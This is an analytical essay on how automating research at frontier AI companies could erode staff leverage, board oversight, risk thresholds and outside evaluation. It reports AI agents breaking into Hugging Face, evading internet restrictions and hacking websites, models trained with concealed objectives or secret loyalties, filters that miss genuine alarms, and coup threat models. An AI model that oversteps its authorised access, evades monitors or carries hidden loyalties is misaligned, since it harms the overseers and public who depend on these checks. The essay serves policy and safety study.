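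AI companies are already open about this pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Ball applies similar reasoning to countries in *These Parchment Barriers*. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, which has given those people a say. If machines can fight, administer and do the work that produces tax revenue, rulers need fewer people's consent. A similar shift inside an AI company would be much smaller and less alarming, since courts, customers and governments still constrain the company. But it may also come earlier, because the company's own research is among the first work it is trying to automate.

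### What has happened to staff so far?

Frontier companies have so far added jobs as they automated. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If Anthropic needed only code from its engineers, it could have dismissed most of them.

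OpenAI has been less consistent. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* reports that in January 2026 Altman said the company would "dramatically slow down" hiring. He wanted to avoid hiring aggressively and then finding that AI could do so much that the company needed fewer people. Tangermann suspects that money was a reason too. Two months later, however, the company reportedly planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. Altman apparently expects to need fewer people eventually but still wants thousands more now.

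Total headcount is a poor measure of demand for researchers. OpenAI's planned hires included sales staff and specialists to help customers use its products. A company could double its workforce by hiring for such roles while needing fewer people to build its models.

Anthropic's filing allows a rough comparison of what it spends on staff with what it earns:

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
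|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $1.4 billion | about $16.8 billion |
| Personnel costs | $489 million | $1,711 million |
| Personnel costs as a share of revenue | about 36% | about 10% |
| Personnel costs per employee | about $250,000 | about $320,000 |
| Revenue per employee over the previous year | $1.4 million | $6.6 million |

The personnel costs come from TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and the 2026 revenue comes from Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. The 2025 revenue is the difference between Mint's nine-month figure and the half-year figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The 2025 cost per employee is the least certain figure because it assumes about 1,900 staff, an estimate made by dividing revenue by revenue per employee.

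This doesn't show that staff have become easier to replace, even though it resembles the case in which AI raises output tenfold and staff get more money but a smaller share. Revenue also rises when a company sells more of a model it has already built, even if nobody could replace the people who built it. Epoch AI notes that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry and is much higher in financial services than in labour-intensive businesses. High revenue per employee in finance doesn't mean that star traders have no leverage.

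Staff also earn a lot that these costs don't include. Outstanding stock options at Anthropic were worth about $98 billion more in June 2026 than it would cost their holders to exercise them, and about half of that value had already vested. This is around 20 times what the company spent on personnel in the first nine months of the year. But much of the gain comes from options granted when the company was worth far less, so it is better evidence of the leverage staff had when they negotiated those options than of their leverage now.

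Compute is a better sign that a company's fallback is growing, because agents need chips to replace anyone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and about $3.1 billion on personnel. Most of that compute probably would not help much in a strike now, because some of it serves customers and agents still need people to direct their research. But if agents became reliable, the company would already have much of the hardware it needed to work without its researchers.

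There is no sign yet that executives have stopped listening to employees. OpenAI staff forced the company's president to back down in 2026 (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). One would expect growing headcount, rising pay and continued concessions if automation makes staff more valuable, but also if their leverage rises until agents can work alone and then falls.

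### Could staff gain leverage instead?

The most optimistic view is that AI will turn ordinary employees into managers. In Asirvatham and Mokski's *The future of the firm*, two OpenAI employees recall that they began managing teams of AI agents there at 24. According to the Korean summary *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), they expect employees to gain more control over their work and the economy to contain many small firms alongside some giant AI holding companies. This would help researchers in particular, because those who could start a company with a few colleagues and a thousand agents would have a better alternative to their current jobs. They would still need to buy compute, often from the companies they had left.

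The essay is an opinion piece that draws on economic literature and presents no new data. One of its arguments also points the other way. Asirvatham and Mokski think that broadly capable AI is harder to build than a narrow tool but easier for a company to adopt. Employees are usually the first to adopt narrow tools, which help them with their own work, but an executive can directly install a system that does a whole team's job. Employees may therefore gain control while AI takes over individual tasks, then lose it when AI takes over the work of whole teams.

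In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone in an AI company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and people to adapt, partly by working closely with AI. This is persuasive for most occupations because slow adoption protects them, but AI researchers work for the one kind of employer that can use a new model immediately.

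If agents let one researcher produce ten times as much useful research, a company with enough money and compute may want to hire more researchers rather than fewer. Scarce compute limits this, since every additional researcher's agents need chips too. The extra demand for researchers also lasts only as long as a person with agents does clearly better than agents alone. In chess, people working with computers were once stronger than computers alone, but now a person's input usually makes the computer's play worse.

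AI tools might also help staff watch their leaders. An employee could ask an agent to read every change to a training program over six months and flag any that were unexplained, which would once have taken a team. With such tools, 5 employees might notice as much as 100 do now. But the company decides which files an employee's agents can open, and it can record what the employee asks them to look for. Leaders can also use similar agents to look for leakers. And better information doesn't help an employee much if their objection does the company no harm.

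Finally, the AI systems might refuse some requests, which could limit a company's ability to do without its employees' cooperation. If the systems reliably declined to hide a dangerous test result, for example, a leader who wanted to hide it would still need people to help. Unlike employees, AI agents also have no salary or shares to lose by refusing.

The agents' refusals would be a fragile check, however. The company trains the agents and could train them to comply, or use a version that refuses less. For now it would need staff to do that, and they could decline, but a company that had automated its research might not need them. Agents are also less varied than people. A single objector among 100 employees may matter, whereas copies of one model will tend to comply or refuse together. Developers also can't easily build a system that refuses bad orders from the company's leaders without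 the risk that it will refuse good ones, such as an order to stop.

### What would show who is right?

The most direct evidence would be what happens to research when people are absent. A company would have a strong fallback if researchers left, provided its models kept improving at the usual rate after a whole team resigned or through a long holiday when only agents worked. Its fallback would be weak if experiments piled up unread. Companies could test this by leaving some projects entirely to agents for a month and comparing them with similar projects run by people. Published rates of success without human help are an easier substitute, if they cover work lasting weeks and not only hours.

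Hiring data would be more informative if companies reported it by role and seniority. If a company needs people more as its agents improve, it should keep hiring junior researchers. If leverage is moving to a small group, junior hiring should fall and the gap between top and middle pay should widen. If researchers in general are becoming replaceable, companies should eventually stop matching rivals' offers, even for well-known people. Pay may give little warning of this, because a company has reason to pay people very well until shortly before it can do without them.

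Executives' decisions may reveal a loss of staff leverage earlier than pay does. As staff lose leverage, executives are likely to become less willing to accept major demands, such as delaying a release, while still granting minor ones, such as a new hotline. It would also help to know how many employees worked directly on each new model, and how many of them could have explained how it was trained.

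## What would happen to internal checks on company decisions?

Leaders who no longer needed their staff could still face other checks inside the company. A safety team might warn that a model is dangerous, a written rule might call for a delay, or the board might dismiss the chief executive. These checks all depend on people who find out about a decision in time, have the authority to stop or expose it, and are willing to say no.

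### What each check needs

| Check | Information | Time | Authority | Who has to say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | How the company trained a model and how the model behaves | To test the model before people rely on it | Usually only to advise | The head of the team |
| Written risk threshold | A trustworthy measurement | To measure before the next model is ready | Whatever the company promised to do on crossing it | Whoever rules on whether the company has crossed it |
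| Board or trust | An account of events that doesn't come only from the chief executive | To meet, ask questions and vote | To replace the company's leaders | A majority of the members |
| Staff who carry out an order | What the order is for | To understand it before acting | None on paper, but they can refuse | Anyone the company can't easily replace |

Suppose a chief executive wants to give a new internal model access to all of the company's code and chips before the safety team has finished testing it. Today, engineers have to set up the access, and some of them will ask about the tests. They tell the safety team, which objects, but the chief executive goes ahead. A member of the safety team then tells a board member, who raises it at the next meeting.

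If agents run the company's computers, the chief executive can have them set up the access overnight. No engineer hears of the plan, so nobody tells the safety team, which might find the change in a log a week later, when other projects already rely on the model. The director hears nothing, or hears about a model that is already in use and has caused no trouble so far, so none of the company's checks has worked even though all of them are still formally in place.

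Safety staff at Anthropic already rely on other AI systems to see most of what agents do. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes a filter that cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also threw out most of the genuine ones. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews. He also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

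Anthropic now reviews a model's risks before staff start using it widely, but the review is brief, consists mostly of discussions among key people, and relies mainly on tests of earlier versions of the model. As an extra precaution, the company at first allowed its internal Model 2 to be used only in places with better controls.

Boards are even slower. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and shares it with the directors. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

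Directors also need insiders to tell them what executives leave out. Sutskever later testified that before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he sent its independent directors a 52-page memo that drew heavily on evidence from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. A board might never get such a memo if the company had only twenty employees and they all owed their jobs to the chief executive.

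### AI workers that obey one person

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this reasoning to its extreme, the seizure of a whole country:

1. Nobody can seize power alone. A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse.
2. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove the need for their cooperation.
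3. So a few people, or even one, could seize power with the help of AI, including in countries where a coup would fail today.

The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace people with AI workers that obey only that leader. Someone who controls a system's training could make it secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them for planning, hacking or designing weapons when nobody else has anything comparable. The people who might do this include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

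A chief executive could use the same means for something much smaller, such as keeping a failed safety test from the board. Agents that obeyed only the chief executive would not tell a director about the test. An AI monitor secretly loyal to the chief executive would not flag it. Directors without access to the company's strongest model would struggle to check what the chief executive told them.

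Companies already build AI agents to follow instructions, so AI workers could be obedient without any plot. Hidden loyalties are more speculative. Nobody has publicly reported finding one in a commercial model, but Anthropic showed in 2025 that a model can be trained to pursue a concealed objective. It asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. Most outsiders who wanted to check a company's models would have the same limited access.

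Anthropic's policy recommends that companies whose AI research is largely automated restrict the ability of employees, including the chief executive, to get around the rules on using their models. But Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. That would help keep a check on the company's leaders only if they could not switch off or retrain the AI that searches the logs.

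The argument depends on AI systems that can replace people in most of the relevant jobs. Today's agents still fail at many research tasks that take a few hours, so they could not run a company, let alone a country. Taking control of a country would also be much harder than controlling a company. But the check most at risk is the need for employees' cooperation, and a company could lose that check long before anyone could stage a coup.

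### Behind closed doors

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argue that a company could advance quickly by using its best models for its own research without releasing anything. The company could lose control of its systems before anyone outside knew how capable they were, or its leaders could gather economic and eventually political power without anyone noticing in time to object.

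Anthropic's recent history fits the first part of this argument. Much of METR's published evidence for the acceleration comes from three models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new.

Even knowing a model's general test scores may not be enough, because a model can look only slightly better overall and still be much better at the work that matters for automating research. Model 2 barely outscored Anthropic's best public model on the company's index of overall capability. Anthropic also tests whether a model can find the cause of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. On that test, the public model Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

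But the secrecy was far from complete. By mid-August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported that the model existed and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Outsiders learned this within weeks of the end of training because the company's own policy requires it to report on internal models that pose significantly greater risks. A company that wanted to hide such a model would not have written that rule, or would have found a reason not to apply it.

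### Restraints from outside

Rival companies would be one outside restraint on a chief executive whom nobody inside the company could stop. As long as several companies have models of similar strength, none can dominate the others for long. This protects the public from any single company, but it does much less to help directors and staff check their own leaders, because competition gives those leaders a constant reason to overrule anyone who asks for a delay.

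Governments can intervene more directly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over cybersecurity concerns like those that had led it to put export controls on Anthropic. A government willing to do this could also stop a company whose leaders had escaped every internal check, provided it knew what was happening. But a staggered release restricts only customers' use of a model, so the company can still use it internally. And Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state at least as much as chief executives. A president who wanted obedient AI systems might find them much easier to get from a company without internal checks.

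AI companies also depend on suppliers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand, so it needs years of revenue or more money from investors. A company that rents its chips would also be in serious trouble if the owner switched them off. But suppliers have little reason to ask how a customer makes its decisions as long as it pays.

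Automation could also make a company easier to steal. Someone who takes over a research company by force or fraud gains little if the researchers quit, but AI agents doing the research may keep working for whoever holds the passwords, whether that is a government, a criminal or a hostile investor. This gives the company's leaders a selfish reason to let several people block important decisions.

They could also respond by trusting fewer people. Anthropic's current security standard is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, whom the company explicitly excluded from it in May 2025. Closing that gap would be sensible, but one way to do it is to tell staff less. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of its risk reports, explaining that some information had become too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grew. It now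 guarantees an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees, less than 4% of the 5,300 it had in September, and gives the others a version with as few redactions as possible. The change probably makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice when the public version is misleading.

### Who can overrule whom?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are not employees and have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. So on paper, the Trust can replace most of the board, which can then replace the chief executive.

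But Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus that a special Class F share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. The Trust takes charge only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

Employees may therefore have leverage that doesn't depend on their work. If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Trust, employees could refuse even after AI agents had taken over all the research. But if those votes come with shares, employees lose them when they sell. And if the company needs fewer people, the founders will have fewer employees to persuade.

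The Trust has little direct say over individual decisions, such as whether to start using a new model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing it, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development continues, then inform the board and the Trust. Those two bodies must approve a risk report only if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the risk other companies are already creating. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report.

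OpenAI's structure gives a nonprofit more direct authority. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint all the directors of the business and replace them at any time, according to the company's page *Our structure*. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, a power that Delaware's attorney general secured before allowing the restructuring. This is a stronger check than any the Trust has over a single decision at Anthropic. But at the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the business had almost the same directors, including Altman, so most of the people who could block the business's decisions were also running it.

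Automation could strengthen a board. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, then reinstated him because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board that could rely on agents to do the research would have much less to fear from a walkout, whether its decision protected the public or was a terrible mistake. This would work only if the agents, and the people who controlled access to the company's systems, followed the board's instructions rather than those of the dismissed chief executive.

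### Two years of progress in one

A written threshold is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do, so that its leaders don't have to decide under pressure. Anthropic has one for automated research and reached it in 2026.

The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of progress in one. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen when that was the case. For the acceleration to count, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

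Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both its compute and the efficiency of its methods, for a combined ninefold gain. If the pace of progress doubles, the company makes two years of gains in one year, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Anthropic rewords the threshold |
| 8 May | METR finds that Anthropic's February report does not adequately support its conclusion about automated research |
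| 8 July | Anthropic rewords the threshold again |
| Mid-August | Anthropic reports that, as of 15 July, AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| After METR's report | Anthropic states in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on the August report. They also propose any changes to the threshold, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Trust. So the people who decided the official answer had plans that might have suffered if it had been yes.

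Under Anthropic's July change, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress dry up, because overall progress might then continue without accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic explained it openly, admitting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But the company redefined the threshold one week before the date on which it measured itself against it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour it anyway, because the original idea was to agree on the response in advance.

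In August, readers of the public report could learn only that the speed-up was below two. They could not see the private figures from which METR later calculated 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but it would also have been true if the speed-up had been 1.2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of normal progress per year, much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

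Directors, trustees and at least 200 employees were entitled to see the unredacted report and could have disputed the public version, but none is publicly known to have done so. METR challenged Anthropic twice. In May, it objected, among other things, that the company's argument missed the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could fully replace researchers. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. But METR had the figures only because Anthropic chose to share them.

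Rodriguez reports that Anthropic declared it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company could have used the wording of its policy to argue otherwise, since METR's estimates imply that it is progressing only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. It deserves some credit for this, though securities law may also have encouraged it to be candid, because a company selling shares to the public can face lawsuits over misleading statements in its filings.

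### What happened after the threshold?

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications. In an earlier statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish had promised that the company's analysis of its pace would also cover where it stood against its policy and describe new safety and security measures. Meanwhile, Anthropic had finished training two more models since the August report.

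Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. These include ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-equipped attackers, complete logs of AI development, and more thorough alignment tests. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as targets against which it will grade itself, not as "hard commitments". In August, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to implementing all the measures it had planned for this threshold, and that they would be insufficient even if it did.

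If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the danger, Anthropic must let at least one outside reviewer see the full version and publish an assessment. This requirement doesn't give the reviewer any power to stop a model. The next report is due by about mid-February 2027.

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. It worries most about progress that keeps accelerating until the combined gain from compute and better methods is between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. These gains multiply, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, three years bring 9 × 9 × 9, or 729-fold, and reaching the lower end of the range takes only a little more than three years of progress in one. METR would not have been surprised to find Anthropic's pace near three times the old one in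 October. A steady threefold pace would be less dangerous than one that kept rising, but a company that waits for the warning may not have much time left to respond.

### The promise to pause

Reaching a threshold could have had much greater consequences before 24 February 2026. Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy that day.

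Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI is a close rival, so Anthropic is unlikely to have the clear evidence required in the first situation, and the policy requires less of it as the race gets closer.

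Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious reason for the change, since a pledge that only makes the world less safe is not worth keeping. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it.

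A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus. Odysseus expects the Sirens' song to change his mind, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him however much he begs. The plan depends on the crew refusing him. Anthropic's leaders could propose releasing themselves from their commitments, and the board agreed.

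### Companies that did stop

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models more than once, at considerable cost. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

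Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI's shares this year, calling it "ill-advised" because of the safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

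These decisions are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition. Somebody found the problems and the information reached people with the authority to act, who then did. Anthropic made smaller interruptions of its own in August, when it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

It is less clear whether any internal check forced OpenAI's leaders to stop. The accounts attribute the pauses to the company, so they could reflect pressure from researchers, a demand from the safety committee or Altman's own judgement. If Altman chose to pause, no check overruled him, and another chief executive might have decided differently on the same evidence. OpenAI was also responding to break-ins and failed tests, which are hard to ignore. A gradual doubling in the pace of research is easier to ignore because it has no victims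 and triggers no alarm. When Anthropic reported signs of acceleration in August, it did not slow its development broadly, according to Axios.

Shelving a release can even widen the gap between the models a company has and the ones outsiders can see, because the company may keep using the shelved model internally. The September pause was stricter because it also covered OpenAI's own use of its best models. But the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI quadrupled between August and October, so either the pause ended quickly or the company's other models were good enough for researchers to keep working with.

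## What could keep those checks working?

A company whose research relies on AI agents would need new ways to make sure people learn of decisions in time and can refuse to go along with them. Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have proposed several, but as of late 2026 most are still pilots, promises or partial laws.

| Measure | What it would restore | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on research automation | Information | Mostly voluntary |
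| Evaluators inside the company | Information | Under way at Anthropic, short pilots at OpenAI |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Information | Law in California and the EU, with gaps |
| Required testing by outsiders | Information, and authority if an agency can block a model | Mostly proposals |
| Approval by several people | Refusal | In use for some security controls |
| Contracts, seats and votes for staff | Authority and refusal | No known agreement at a frontier company |
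| AI reviewers and AI refusals | Information and refusal | Reviewers in wide use, refusals dependent on training |
| A compulsory wait between models | Time | 14 days at Anthropic, no law |

### Reporting on research automation

Almost all of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response. Their most common suggestions included more visibility into the models a company uses internally and compulsory reports on how far it has automated its research. One participant said the trouble with red lines is that the more concretely a rule defines one, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its own threshold, which fits this description. A reporting rule doesn't require anyone to set a threshold in advance.

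The most useful figures would show how much a company still depends on people. They include how often agents finish research tasks without help, how much compute those agents use, how quickly the models improve, and how many employees worked on each model. Companies already collect some of this data. METR notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all largely unpublished. A company could publish the totals and give the details only to a regulator, so that rivals would learn little about its methods.

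California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. It doesn't require them to report how much of their research is done by AI. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from the documents they must publish, but they have to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

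An outsider who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using four criteria that included how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were convincing. Omissions are harder to check. Anthropic asked for no comment on specific redactions in the February report, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave out the underlying evidence. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

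thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its own policy alongside it. Required reports would still make lying riskier than silence, but somebody has to be in a position to notice the lie.

### Evaluators inside the company

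Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough because a company may have used the model internally long before release, and some of the worst dangers could arise during that time. Much also depends on the company's procedures, and testing the model alone can't show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final model could not have caught them.

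In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to what employees have. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models. He compared the team to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this on 12 September, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

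The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open and announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR separates this team from its other staff, and that Anthropic withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies.

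OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The largest published commitment is with Apollo Research, whose terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
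| Scope | Access roughly like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims about particular models and periods, over four months |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues who work on risk | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can suggest names |
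| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that supports them |

Anthropic's terms also restrict the company more than those for METR's study of its pace, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The company's other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, needs approval to publish.

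OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators have no access to Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, says that when he asked colleagues why auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, nobody had a good answer.

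The pilots are still useful. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication that others can criticise. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

Even with full access, a small team can't check everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. For each member of METR's team, Anthropic has almost 900 employees and about 5,000 running agents. Random checks can help a small team find repeated problems, but it will probably miss a single bad decision unless somebody tells it where to look. If a company skips a safety step in 1% of its changes to training,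 someone who checks 300 changes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If the company skips the step only once in 10,000 changes, the chance is about 3%.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who may not want to risk losing access to future models. A law could let a regulator choose the evaluators and bill the companies. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms don't give any evaluator the power to stop a training run.

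### Whistleblower law and required testing

Legal protection makes it safer for an employee to tell an evaluator or regulator where to look. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who tell California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

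But this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while repairing a data pipeline might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers legal violations. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for telling a journalist.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But a dangerous speed-up in research would not necessarily breach the AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection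 Act, introduced in 2025, would protect staff who report dangers that break no existing law, and companies could not make them waive this right.

None of these laws increases the number of people who know something worth reporting. In the earlier example, each of 100 witnesses had a 2% chance of reporting a problem. If there were only five witnesses, each would need about a 33% chance for the problem to be as likely to be exposed. Legal protection would have to make people 16 times as willing to report, and an effect that large seems unlikely.

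Required testing is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's courage. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. The EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced models calls for independent evaluators in many cases and says they should have "appropriate" access. Anthropic supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois, but its chief executive, Amodei, now wants more. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slow pace of politics with the speed of AI. The Decoder reports that he called there for compulsory tests by qualified third parties in four areas, including automated research. Under this proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

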